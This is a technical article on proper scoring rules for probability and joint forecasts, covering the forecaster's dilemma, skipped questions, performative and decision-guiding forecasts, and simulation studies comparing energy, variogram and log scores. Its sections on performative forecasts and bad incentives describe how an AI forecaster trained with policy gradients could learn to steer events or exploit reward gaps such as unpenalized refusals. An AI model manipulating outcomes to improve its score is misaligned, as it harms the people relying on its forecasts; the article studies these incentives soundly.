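After a crash, people ask who predicted it. Suppose the stock market falls by 25% in one year out of ten and by 5% in the others, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. Every year, an honest forecaster gives a 10% chance of the larger fall and a 90% chance of the smaller one, while an alarmist always predicts a fall of 25%. If an evaluator scores only the crash years, the alarmist has a perfect record.

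This problem is called the forecaster's dilemma, a name Allen and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Lerch and colleagues. Scoring forecasts only when a crash happens amounts to weighting the score by the outcome, which makes the score improper.

The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight on thresholds instead:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² w(x) dx.

If w(x) is 1 above some level t and 0 below it, the calculation is simple. The evaluator replaces every value below t with t, in both the forecast and the outcome, and computes the ordinary CRPS. With t at 15%, a fall of 5% becomes 15% and a fall of 25% stays as it is. These are the expected losses in percentage points:

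| Forecast | CRPS in crash years only | Threshold-weighted CRPS in all years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 16.2 | 0.9 |
| Always a 25% fall | 0 | 9.0 |

The score now penalizes the alarmist for nine false alarms in every ten years. With this weight, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores differences among falls smaller than 15%. A small positive weight below the threshold makes it strictly proper again.

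Allen and colleagues extend the method to every kernel score, including the energy and variogram scores. They wanted to evaluate forecasts of floods and other disasters that can result from a combination of moderate events. The evaluator transforms the forecast samples and the outcome in the same way, then applies the usual score. For the company that fails only if a rate cut is both late and large, the evaluator could leave that combination in place and move the other three combinations to a single point. The energy score then becomes 1.41 times the Brier score for "late and large". With several quantities, though, a weight doesn't determine a unique transformation (Allen, 2023, *Weighted scoringRules*), so the evaluator has to choose one.

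Another approach scores the forecast's conditional distribution given a crash, but only when a crash happens. The score ignores the stated probability of a crash, and it is undefined if the forecast gave a crash zero probability, which can easily happen with a small ensemble. Allen therefore recommends it only for events that aren't rare, or with weights that are positive everywhere.

Training sets can reproduce the forecaster's dilemma without anyone intending it. Journalists write more about crashes that happened than about those that didn't, so too many of the questions drawn from news reports may be about crashes that happened. A model trained on them would learn to overpredict crashes.

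### Letting forecasters skip questions

Suppose a forecaster's belief is 0.95 on the easy half of the questions and 0.6 on the hard half. Its expected Brier loss is 0.048 on each easy question and 0.24 on each hard one. Answering only the easy questions lowers its expected average loss from 0.144 to 0.048, although its forecasts are no better.

The usual response is to give every skipped question a fixed score. For yes-or-no questions, a loss of 0.25 works well, which is the loss a report of 0.5 always gets. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is q and reports it honestly has an expected loss of q(1 − q). This is below 0.25 unless q is 0.5, so answering never has a higher expected loss than skipping. If the loss for skipping were 0.16, forecasters would skip every question on which their belief lay between 0.2 and 0.8.

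Metaculus gives skipped questions zero points, so whether a forecaster gains by skipping depends on where the score sets zero. Its Baseline score sets zero at the result of a uniform forecast. A forecaster who believes and reports 80% expects to earn 28 points, so answering is better than skipping. Its Peer score, which determines tournament ranks, sets zero at the other forecasters' average score, so someone who expects to do worse than that on a question can gain by skipping it.

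For joint forecasts, the evaluator also needs a rule for partial answers. If a forecaster gives probabilities for timing and for size but not for their combinations, the evaluator can fill in the table by assuming that timing and size are independent. In the rate-cut example, this makes the forecaster's expected log loss 0.193 higher than if it had stated the true table.

When the training reward is a negative Brier score, the highest possible reward is zero. A pipeline that gave zero to refusals and unreadable answers would therefore treat them as perfect forecasts, and GRPO would make them more common, especially on hard questions.

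### Forecasts that influence the event

A published forecast can change what people do. Machine learning researchers call such forecasts performative, a term Hudson (2024) traces in *Joint Scoring Rules* to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

Suppose that when a forecaster reports r, the event's probability becomes f(r) = 0.1 + 0.8r. The only accurate report is 0.5, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected Brier loss is

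(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)) = 0.1 + 0.6r − 0.6r².

The accurate report has an expected loss of 0.25, the highest of any report. Reporting 0 or 1 has an expected loss of 0.1. In ordinary forecasting, the term f(1 − f) is fixed, so the forecaster can only reduce the error (r − f)². Here the forecaster can also make the event more predictable. A report of 0 is off by 0.1, but it lowers the event's probability from 0.5 to 0.1.

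Weaker influence causes smaller errors. If a report of r makes the event's probability 0.56 + 0.2r, the accurate report is 0.70, but a report of 0.77 has the lowest expected loss, and it makes the true probability 0.71. In general, if the probability f(r) changes by α for each unit of r, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies r − f(r) = α(r − ½). Once α exceeds 0.5, the best report is always 0 or 1.

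In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that for every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, there are cases where exactly one report is accurate but another scores better. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, the report with the best expected Brier score was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced.

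For yes-or-no events with limited influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that bring the best report as close to accuracy as desired, but the stakes under these scores vary exponentially. An error near a probability of 2/3 might cost a human forecaster millions of dollars, while the same error near 1/2 might cost a few cents. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily small errors, so this remedy fails for joint forecasts, where even two yes-or-no quantities have four possible outcomes. For yes-or-no events, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate.

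Accuracy isn't always enough, either. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Publishing a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would make the probability of a run exactly that number. The expected Brier score is the same for 0.1 and 0.9, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.1, the forecast that makes a run unlikely.

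Whether training encourages such influence depends on the method. In the first example, a report of r makes the probability f(r) = 0.1 + 0.8r. If a developer observes the outcome, treats it as fixed and adjusts r by gradient descent on the Brier loss, the average adjustment is proportional to f(r) − r. A report of 0.9 produces a probability of 0.82, so the report moves down on average, and training settles near 0.5. A policy gradient method such as GRPO instead makes reports more likely if they earned a good score, including any gain from changing the outcome. If each report is followed by its own outcome, training moves reports toward 0 or 1. On questions that have already resolved, both methods reward accuracy because the forecast cannot affect the outcome.

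### Forecasts that choose an action

When a forecast influences the outcome, there may be no accurate forecast to give. In a stylized example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases exceeds 0.5, and distancing always prevents them. The true probability is then 0 after any forecast above 0.5 and 1 after any other forecast, so no forecast can match it. Some COVID-19 forecasters have reduced the problem by forecasting only a short time ahead, before policy changes can have much effect.

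A conditional forecast can solve the problem of a forecast changing the outcome it predicts. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is accurate whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, so the conditions must be detailed enough to capture all of the forecast's influence. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. The forecast for a restaurant could still influence which dish they order there.

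When someone uses conditional forecasts to make a decision, a proper score can reward a dishonest forecast. Suppose program A would succeed with probability 0.5 and program B with probability 0.25, and a government picks the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the government picks A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A and is honest about B, the government picks B, and the expected loss is 0.19. The forecaster has halved the chance of success to be scored on an outcome that is easier to predict, and the false forecast for A is never scored because the government doesn't run A.

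The problem also affects decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each action and the decision maker follows the final forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market pays traders for improving the forecast of the chosen option. It currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9.

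Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action requires the decision maker to give every action some chance of being chosen. Randomizing isn't sufficient on its own, because the evaluator also has to divide the loss by the probability of the chosen action. Here are the expected losses for the two programs:

| Rule | Honest report | A reported as 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always pick the higher forecast | 0.250 | 0.188 |
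| Pick it 90% of the time | 0.244 | 0.203 |
| Pick it 90% of the time and divide the loss by the action's probability | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Dividing the loss by the action's probability is inverse probability weighting again, so each action's loss has an average weight of one and the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. But the government now picks the worse program 10% of the time, and when it does, the loss is multiplied by ten. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

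Alternatively, the decision maker can pay according to how well things turn out. The forecaster then wants the best action, but any forecast that leads to it earns the same. Boeken and colleagues restore a strict incentive for honesty about the chosen action by adding a proper score too small to make a worse action attractive. If the payment is 1 for success, plus 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss), an honest forecaster expects 0.65, and one who steers the government to program B expects 0.41. This method requires a measure of success and a known minimum gap between the values of the actions.

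If the government runs the chosen program in many similar cities, the evaluator can instead estimate how far the forecast was from the true success rate. For n cities with an observed success rate p̂ and a forecast p, Boeken and colleagues use

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in p̂, so an honest forecast has an expected loss of zero for either program, and the easier question has no advantage. A similar formula exists for the energy score, which covers joint forecasts. Both formulas need at least two results for each action taken, so neither works for a one-off decision.

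Hudson removes the incentive by making forecasters compete. Each forecaster's payoff is its score minus the others' average score. Steering the government toward an easier question improves everyone's score equally, so nobody gains. The government also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts that stops any one forecaster from hiding a good option. It can believe the most favorable forecast for each program, choose at random which forecaster to believe or, if there are only two forecasters, average their forecasts. If every forecaster knows the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the government takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. The proof doesn't cover forecasters with different information, as real forecasters have.

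Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions, and deliberately let the networks learn from how their forecasts affected the choice of action. With an ordinary log score, the networks became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, overall accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Competition between two different forecasts from the same network also removed manipulation that the network had already learned, faster than ordinary training in which the forecasts could not influence the choice.

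### Adding terms to a proper score

Developers sometimes add terms to a reward to encourage confidence or consistency. Suppose the loss is the Brier loss minus a sharpness bonus of b(r − ½)², with b below 1. If the true probability is q, the best report satisfies

r − ½ = (q − ½)/(1 − b),

as long as this gives a value between 0 and 1. With b = 0.2, a forecaster who believes 0.7 should report 0.75, and one who believes 0.9 should report 1.

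A penalty for disagreeing with a crowd moves the best report in the other direction, toward the crowd's average forecast. If c(r − m)² is added to the Brier score, where r is the report and m is the crowd's average, the best report for a forecaster who believes q is (q + cm)/(1 + c). With c = 0.5, a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best to report 0.6 when the crowd's average is 0.4. A similar penalty can make a forecaster understate the dependence between events. Adding half the squared distance from the independent table to the Brier score over cells lowers the best report for "early and small" from 0.4 to 0.35.

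Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularized scores because such scores can reward dishonesty even when the forecast has no influence on the outcome. Adding a term to a score is safe if the honest report also minimizes the term's expected value. A penalty for incoherence meets this condition when the forecaster's beliefs are coherent, though a coherent forecast can still be inaccurate.

Proper scores multiplied by positive weights also pass this test, provided that the weights don't depend on the forecast or the outcome. But the weights can change the best answer for a model that can't give the true probability for every question. Suppose a model can't distinguish two kinds of question, with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, so it must give both the same answer. With equal weights and equal numbers of questions, its best answer is 0.4. If the evaluator triples the weight on the 0.6 questions,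 its best answer is 0.5. A model that can tell them apart should answer 0.2 and 0.6 under either weighting.

### Bad incentives and ordinary learning errors

A model trained on a proper score may still report 0.9 for events that happen 70% of the time, because it has seen too little data or misread the evidence. More data or better training should reduce this error. But if reporting 0.9 earns more reward on average than reporting 0.7, better training will make the model report 0.9 more reliably.

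Most of these bad incentives can affect a forecaster that doesn't understand what it is doing. Sharpness bonuses, unpenalized refusals, selected outcomes and rewards for rank can all distort a model trained on old questions, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever earns more reward. An evaluator can detect the distortion by applying a strictly proper score to every question in a fixed test set.

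Influencing events is different because it can improve a score only if the forecast has consequences. If training rewards reflect those consequences, a model can learn to influence events without understanding that it does so. Otherwise, it has to anticipate its own effect. Hudson describes how this could happen even if nobody trains for it directly. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or learn to seek good scores on historical questions and keep doing so when its forecasts can affect the answer. Developers or markets might also select for influence by keeping the models that score best in use. A test on resolved questions would miss all of this because forecasts can no longer affect those outcomes.

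## Simulation studies of which errors the scores detect

A strictly proper score ranks the true distribution first on average, but with a limited number of outcomes, chance can hide the difference between a good forecast and a bad one. In a simulation study, researchers choose the true distribution, draw outcomes from it, and check how reliably each score ranks it above a forecast with a known flaw.

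### The dispute over the energy score

The energy score's reputation for missing errors in dependence goes back to a technical report, *Discrimination ability of the Energy score* (Pinson and Tastu, 2013). Pinson and Tastu simulated two normally distributed quantities, gave the forecaster the wrong mean, variance or correlation, and measured each error's effect as a percentage of the true forecast's score. Treating perfectly correlated quantities as independent raised the energy score by only 7.4%, and forecasting a correlation of 0.4 when the true one was 0.8 raised it by less than 2%. They also derived that the rise stays below 15% when any number of perfectly correlated, normally distributed quantities are forecast as independent. Errors in the mean had far larger effects, but the ones they plotted reached about 15 standard deviations, which is a much worse mistake than getting a correlation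 wrong.

Florian Ziel and Kevin Berk replied in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* that a percentage is the wrong measure. A percentage compares the extra loss from an error with the loss that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. An evaluator can detect the error more easily when the average difference between two forecasts' scores is large compared with how much that difference varies from one outcome to the next. The Diebold-Mariano test, a standard way to compare forecasts, therefore divides the average difference by its standard error.

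Ziel and Berk repeated the simulation with 512 outcomes and 16,384 samples per forecast. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast correlation of 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by 25% and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by about 175%. The test statistics differed much less between scores. When the true correlation was zero, the statistic was about 4 or more for forecast correlations of at least 0.4 with the Dawid-Sebastiani and energy scores, and at least 0.6 with the variogram score. This comparison favors the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which is equivalent to the log score for normal distributions.

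They then compared different kinds of error that worsened the log score by the same amount. With 256 outcomes, the energy score's average statistic was between about 3 and 8 for every error, and the Dawid-Sebastiani score's was between about 5 and 9. The energy score was weaker than the Dawid-Sebastiani score but detected every kind of error, while the variogram score missed a shift in both means.

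### How many rate cuts it takes

The rate-cut example shows why percentages mislead. The true forecast assigns probability 0.8 to timing and size matching (early and small, or late and large), and the independent forecast assigns 0.5. Under the energy score, the true forecast does better than the independent one by 0.062 when timing and size match and worse by 0.114 when they don't. Its average advantage is 0.0264, with a standard deviation of 0.0703.

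Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing that the true forecast is better than one that ignores the dependence, using a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate. By the normal approximation, this takes (2.49 × 0.0703/0.0264)² ≈ 44 resolved questions with the energy score. It takes 51 with the log score, even though ignoring the dependence raises the log score by 16% and the energy score by only 6.6%. The variogram score rises by 56% but also takes 44 questions.

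With exact probabilities, all these scores compare forecasts by counting how often timing and size match. They differ only in the share of matches needed for the true forecast to have the better total. The energy, variogram and Brier scores require 65% and the log score requires 66%, so the log score needs slightly more questions to favor the true forecast as reliably. With ten questions, the true forecast has the better total 88% of the time under any of these scores.

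This supports Ziel and Berk, but it assumes that the evaluator knows each forecast's exact probabilities. If a language model answers with scenarios instead, the score also depends on which scenarios happen to come up. The last two columns of this table show the number of questions needed when the evaluator draws new answers for each question and uses fair versions of the scores, which are corrected for the size of the ensemble:

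| Score | Rise for the independent forecast | Questions needed with exact probabilities | With 100 answers per forecast | With 8 answers per forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint log score | 16% | 51 | – | – |
| Energy score | 6.6% | 44 | 99 | about 780 |
| Brier score over cells | 14% | 44 | 56 | about 200 |
| Variogram score, order 1 | 56% | 44 | 47 | about 80 |

For this table of outcomes, the energy score equals 0.71 times the sum of the Brier scores for "late" and "large", plus 0.29 times the Brier score for whether the two codes differ. Eight answers often contain too many late cuts or too many large ones by chance, and the energy score gives these chance errors more than twice the weight it gives errors in the dependence. The variogram score ignores them because it depends only on the differences between the two codes. With few samples, then, the energy score is poor at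 detecting wrong dependence, but not for the reason Pinson and Tastu gave.

Ziel and Berk found a similar effect in a harder test. In their example, someone showers every morning at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, so electricity use peaks in exactly one of three hours. One flawed forecast gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak. It has the right marginals but predicts no shower on 30% of mornings. Another flawed forecast is a normal distribution with the right means and covariances. With 32 outcomes and 16,384 samples, the energy score distinguished the truth from all seven flawed forecasts, with average test statistics of about 4 or more. Neither the variogram score nor the Dawid-Sebastiani score distinguished it from all seven.

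When Ziel and Berk reduced the number of samples to 16, the energy score lost much of its ability to detect five of the seven flaws. About 1,000 samples restored that ability for three of the five, but even 16,384 may not have been enough for the two hardest, the forecast with the right marginals and the forecast with the right covariances. The variogram score worked about as well with 16 or 32 samples as with thousands for the flaws it could detect. Ziel and Berk compared each sample with only one other when computing the energy score, which made it somewhat noisier than necessary.

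### Tests with financial models

Real forecasts usually have several flaws at once, which makes them harder to analyze than normal distributions with a single flaw. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues fitted eight statistical models to daily exchange rates, US interest rates and commodity prices, with eight series in each dataset. They treated each model in turn as the true one. For 50 to 82 dates per dataset, they drew 5,000 outcomes from that model and used them to score all eight models' forecasts.

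The results favored the variogram score of order 0.5. When the true model had changing correlations, a flawed model beat it on a single outcome 31% to 32% of the time under this score, compared with 39% to 42% under the energy score and the variogram score of order 1, and 50% to 54% under the variogram score of order 2. Averages over 5,000 outcomes almost always ranked the true model first, except under the variogram score of order 2. Averages over only 100 outcomes sometimes ranked a flawed model first under every score, and did so more often under the energy score than under the variogram scores of order 0.5 and 1.

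Percentage differences between scores can also mislead. The variogram score of order 2 made the most mistakes, even though it showed the largest relative gap between the models and the true model. Across all the tests, the models' average score was 78 times the true model's under order 2, compared with 2.79 times under order 0.5 and 1.23 times under the energy score. Order 2 squares differences that are already squared, so a few extreme outcomes dominate the average.

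The share of single outcomes on which a flawed model wins is an imperfect measure too, because it ignores the size of each win. An overconfident forecaster can win on most outcomes and still lose on average. The averages over 100 outcomes are therefore stronger evidence for order 0.5. But the evidence for order 0.5 is limited evidence about dependence in particular. Six of the eight models used the same kind of copula, so much of what the scores detected was probably error in the marginals. The other two models had the same kind of marginals and differed in whether correlations were constant or changed over time. This was the pair that 100 outcomes often failed to separate, even under order 0.5.

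### Nineteen kinds of error

The most systematic study is *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, by Étienne Marcotte and three colleagues at ServiceNow. They measured statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, for 19 kinds of forecasting error. The forecasts covered between 16 and 4,096 quantities, with up to 16,384 samples per forecast. They used 30 outcomes and the same one-sided 5% test as the rate-cut calculation.

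To make the errors comparable, Marcotte and colleagues adjusted the size of each one until the log score had a power of 0.8. The other scores then show how well they can replace it. The table gives each score's power at its best sample size, averaged over the different numbers of quantities:

| Error in the forecast | Averaged CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
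| Wrong mean for every quantity | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Wrong spread for every quantity (two cases) | 0.52–0.57 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Skewness missed | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Correlation between all quantities missed | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between all quantities invented | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Correlation within separate pairs missed | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
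| One peak forecast instead of two | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Two peaks forecast instead of one | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

An uninformative score has a power of 0.05, and picking the best of several noisy estimates raises this a little. The averaged CRPS can't detect dependence at all, so its power of 0.08 or 0.09 for missed correlations is roughly that of an uninformative score in this table. By that standard, every alternative to the log score failed to detect errors in the number of peaks. The energy score detected some missed correlation, and the Dawid-Sebastiani score detected about twice as much, partly because the simulated quantities were normally distributed. If a score has a power of 0.25 with 30 outcomes, it would need about 200 outcomes to reach 0.8, and if it has a power of 0.5, it would need about 70.

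The energy score looks much worse in these results than in the rate-cut example, partly because the errors were so small. The log score adds up evidence from every pair of quantities, so the researchers had to make each correlation smaller as the number of quantities grew. The missed correlation was 0.21 with 16 quantities and 0.0012 with 4,096. When they increased the correlation with 16 quantities, every score except the CRPS approached a power of 1, although the energy score was still less reliable than the variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores at correlations up to 0.4.

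Sampling noise also puts the alternatives at a disadvantage, because they were estimated from samples while the log score was calculated from exact densities. For missed correlations, a faster version of the energy score reached a power of 0.5 only with 16 quantities and at least 8,192 samples. The variogram score depended much less on the number of samples, as in the rate-cut example. The study is therefore good evidence about forecasts that consist of samples, but it doesn't show that the energy score would do as badly if it were calculated exactly.

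Marcotte and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, using a forecasting model fitted to data from solar power plants. They treated the model as the truth and shuffled its samples to break the links between plants and times. A plant operator relying on the shuffled forecast would lose 2.3% of its profit. With 9,864 quantities, 100 samples and 30 outcomes, the averaged CRPS had a power of 0.05, which means it did not detect the shuffling. The energy and variogram scores both had a power of about 1, probably because output at different solar plants is strongly linked.

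The pattern reversed when they added a small constant to every quantity, an error that cost the operator 5.1% of its profit. The CRPS had a power of 1 and the variogram score 0.05. The energy score was also weak, with a power of 0.10 in the paper's table and 0.19 in its text. The table and text also differ on a third error, multiplying every value by 1.05. The text gives powers of 0.85 for the CRPS and 0.75 for the other two scores, while the table gives 0.37 and 0.30, respectively.

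The energy score did worse on other datasets than on the solar data. When the researchers broke the correlations in forecasts of air pollution and electricity use, its power was 0.34 and 0.35, respectively, compared with 0.30 and 0.71 for the variogram score and 0.05 on both for the CRPS. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers reused the same samples as forecasts and outcomes, which left out some of the noise.

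### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) describes the energy score's sensitivity to correlations as still "being discussed" and cites both sides. The most informative new measurement uses real weather data. In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, Yi and Seo (2026) trained a model to forecast temperature, wind speed, humidity and two kinds of air pressure at 96 South Korean weather stations. They then set the learned correlations to zero and left the marginals unchanged.

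Removing the correlations made the joint log score worse by 2.3 to 4.6 per station, depending on the lead time, but changed the energy score by less than 1%. Most of the change in the log score probably comes from the two pressures, which are almost perfectly correlated because one is calculated from the other. A single pair of normally distributed quantities would need a correlation of about 0.995 to produce even the 2.3. Removing the correlations also made the forecast standard deviation of the difference between the two pressures 9 times as large one hour ahead and 32 times as large two days ahead. An evaluator who cares about that difference could easily find the error by scoring forecasts of the difference directly.

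Yi and Seo conclude that the energy score is less sensitive to dependence. As in the original dispute, a small percentage change doesn't prove this, because it doesn't show how consistent the change was across outcomes. They also report results for a rare event, the combination of hot and dry weather, which occurred about 0.5% of the time. Replacing the learned correlations changed its Brier score by between −4.2% and +0.7%, so discarding good information about dependence improved the score in some cases. Better correlations overall don't guarantee better probabilities for every combination of events, because the model's normal distribution may fit such extremes poorly.

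The two popular sample-based scores, the energy score and the variogram score, can both fail to detect small differences in dependence. *WIRED* (2026) compares a method for forecasting several time series with a variant whose dependence is fixed. On synthetic data, the variant's energy score was worse by 0.00002 ± 0.00003 and its variogram score by 0.00006 ± 0.00004, so neither result clearly favors the full method.

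Given these findings, a low CRPS combined with a high energy score is a less reliable sign of wrong dependence than *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) suggests. Ignoring even strong dependence may raise the energy score by only a few percent, so the score can look low when the dependence is wrong. It can also be high simply because the quantities are hard to predict. Comparing the forecast's score with that of a shuffled version is more informative, because both are scored on the same outcomes.

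### Benchmarks for language models

A benchmark of joint questions for language models is likely to have few resolved questions. The 44 questions in the rate-cut example are an optimistic target, because the dependence there is strong and one of the two forecasts is exactly right. If timing and size match with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, distinguishing the true forecast from the independent one takes about 600 questions under either the log score or the energy score. A benchmark with 50 joint questions can therefore expose a model that ignores a strong link, but a tie on it provides almost no evidence about weaker links.

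Time series researchers have long worked with even fewer outcomes. Marcotte and colleagues list six datasets common in the field. For five of them, researchers usually evaluate forecasts on only five to seven windows, each containing between 240 and 60,000 quantities. One of the datasets, on electricity use, has 5,790 time points, so researchers could have tested far more windows.

Many questions don't help much if a few events decide most of them. Suppose a benchmark has questions about rate cuts at 44 central banks in the same year. A global recession could make many of them cut late and by a large amount, which would favor, on all of those questions, the forecaster who expected timing and size to match. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 44 questions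 provide as much information as about 8 independent ones. No number of questions from that year can provide more information than 10 independent ones, so the evaluator needs at least five years, even with 100 questions in each.

An evaluator who overlooks this correlation will also see differences that aren't there. With 44 questions and ρ = 0.1, the true standard error is 2.3 times the usual estimate, so a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of about 24%. Ziel and Berk acknowledge that score differences are usually correlated, but the standard error they use doesn't account for it. In their example with airline passenger numbers, each forecast covers twelve months and the forecasts start four months apart, so neighboring forecasts share eight months of outcomes.

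The remedy is to treat all the questions that one shock could affect as a single observation. The evaluator can average the score differences within each year, or within each group of questions about the same crisis, and then test whether those averages differ from zero. If the model gives one joint forecast for all the banks, its joint log score for the year is already a single observation. Either way, a benchmark that covers only one year gives no direct evidence of how much the result varies from year to year.

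Improving the form of the answer is easier than collecting more outcomes. In the rate-cut example, going from 8 scenarios to 100 reduces the number of questions needed under the energy score from about 780 to 99, and a table of probabilities reduces it to 44. When a model can give only a few scenarios, the variogram score makes much better use of them, but the evaluator needs another score to catch errors in the marginals. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) reports the energy, variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores. A benchmark that reports several scores in this way should name its main score in advance, because three separate tests at the 5% level can have up to a 15% chance of at least one false alarm.

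## Weather forecasting: checking joint forecasts and training on scores

Weather forecasters have far more outcomes to learn from than a language model benchmark provides. They forecast the same quantities at the same places several times a day and learn the outcomes within days. They can therefore check for each kind of error separately, and in recent years they have also trained neural networks directly on scoring rules.

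### Skill relative to climatology

A raw score partly measures how hard the questions were. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier loss of 0.035 on an event that happens 5% of the time. That looks excellent, but someone who always answers 5% has a loss of 0.0475. Leutbecher (2024), in *Ensemble Verification I*, a training lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. A common reference is climatology, the historical distribution for that place and time of year:

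skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss) / (reference's average loss).

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and a forecaster no better than climatology has a skill of 0. In the example, the skill is 0.26.

Skill also shows how fast a forecast loses its value. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) tested a small neural network on whether the 500 hPa geopotential, which is high in high-pressure systems, would exceed its 95th percentile. The skill was 0.87 one day ahead, 0.65 at five days and 0.26 at ten days. Cheon set the percentiles separately for each grid point and calendar month. With a single global temperature threshold, for example, a forecaster could earn skill just by knowing that the tropics are warmer than the poles.

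The evaluator should average the forecaster's losses and climatology's losses before dividing the first by the second. For a 5% event, climatology's loss is 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Averaging separate ratios would give the cases without the event 361 times as much weight, and a forecaster who believed 0.5 would get the best expected score by reporting 0.003. Dividing by a fixed number, such as climatology's average loss in past years, keeps the score proper.

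### Reliability and resolution

Two forecasters with the same Brier score can have very different faults. In this example, each forecaster gives a high probability on half of the questions and a low one on the other half, and 40% of all the events happen:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High forecast, and how often the event happened | 0.90, 70% | 0.62, 62% |
| Low forecast, and how often the event happened | 0.30, 10% | 0.18, 18% |
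| Brier loss of the issued forecasts | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Brier loss after recalibration | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Brier loss of always answering 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Recalibration means replacing each stated probability with the frequency that followed it. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, uses these three losses to split the score:

loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

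Reliability is the loss that recalibration removes, so lower is better. It is 0.04 for A and zero for B. Resolution is how much the recalibrated forecast improves on climatology, which is 0.09 for A and 0.05 for B. Uncertainty is climatology's loss, 0.24 for both. A overestimates everything but separates the two kinds of question better, so a simple correction would make A the better forecaster. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group, notes that a forecast can have resolution even if its probabilities are wrong. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* shows reliability and resolution next to total skill in its diagrams.

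Siegert's method extends to other scores, including joint ones. Suppose a forecaster gives the independent rate-cut table every time. Recalibration replaces it with the true table, which lowers the expected joint log loss from 1.386 to 1.194. The missing dependence therefore adds a reliability penalty of 0.19 to the joint score, although the separate forecasts of timing and size have none.

The split needs a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 0.3 to only ten questions, the observed frequency will usually differ from 0.3 by chance, and the estimated reliability penalty for that group averages 0.021.

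### Rank histograms for joint forecasts

For an ensemble forecast of one quantity, an evaluator can sort the members and note where the outcome ranks among them. With 20 members, there are 21 possible ranks. If the outcome behaves like one more member, every rank is equally likely, and a histogram of the ranks over many forecasts is flat. A U shape means the outcome falls outside the ensemble too often, so the ensemble is too narrow. A hump means the ensemble is too wide, and a slope means it is biased.

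Joint outcomes have no natural order, so the evaluator first reduces each one to a single number. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, explain that almost any function will do, so the evaluator can choose one that reflects the error of interest. For the rate cut, the number could be 1 if timing and size match (early and small, or late and large) and 0 otherwise. With four samples from the independent forecast and ties broken at random, the outcome gets the highest rank 31% of the time and the lowest 9% of the time. With samples from the true forecast, both figures are 20%. Histograms for timing alone and size alone are flat under either forecast.

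Allen and his co-authors simulated ten linked quantities, with 20 ensemble members and 10,000 forecasts for each kind of error. They also tested forecasts on a 30-by-30 map. Together, the simulations give this picture of what different choices detect:

| Number used for ranking | Bias | Wrong spread | Wrong correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rank over the quantities | Yes | No | Yes |
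| Band depth (how central the values are) | Yes, but not its direction | Yes | Yes |
| Mean of the quantities | Yes | Slightly | Slightly |
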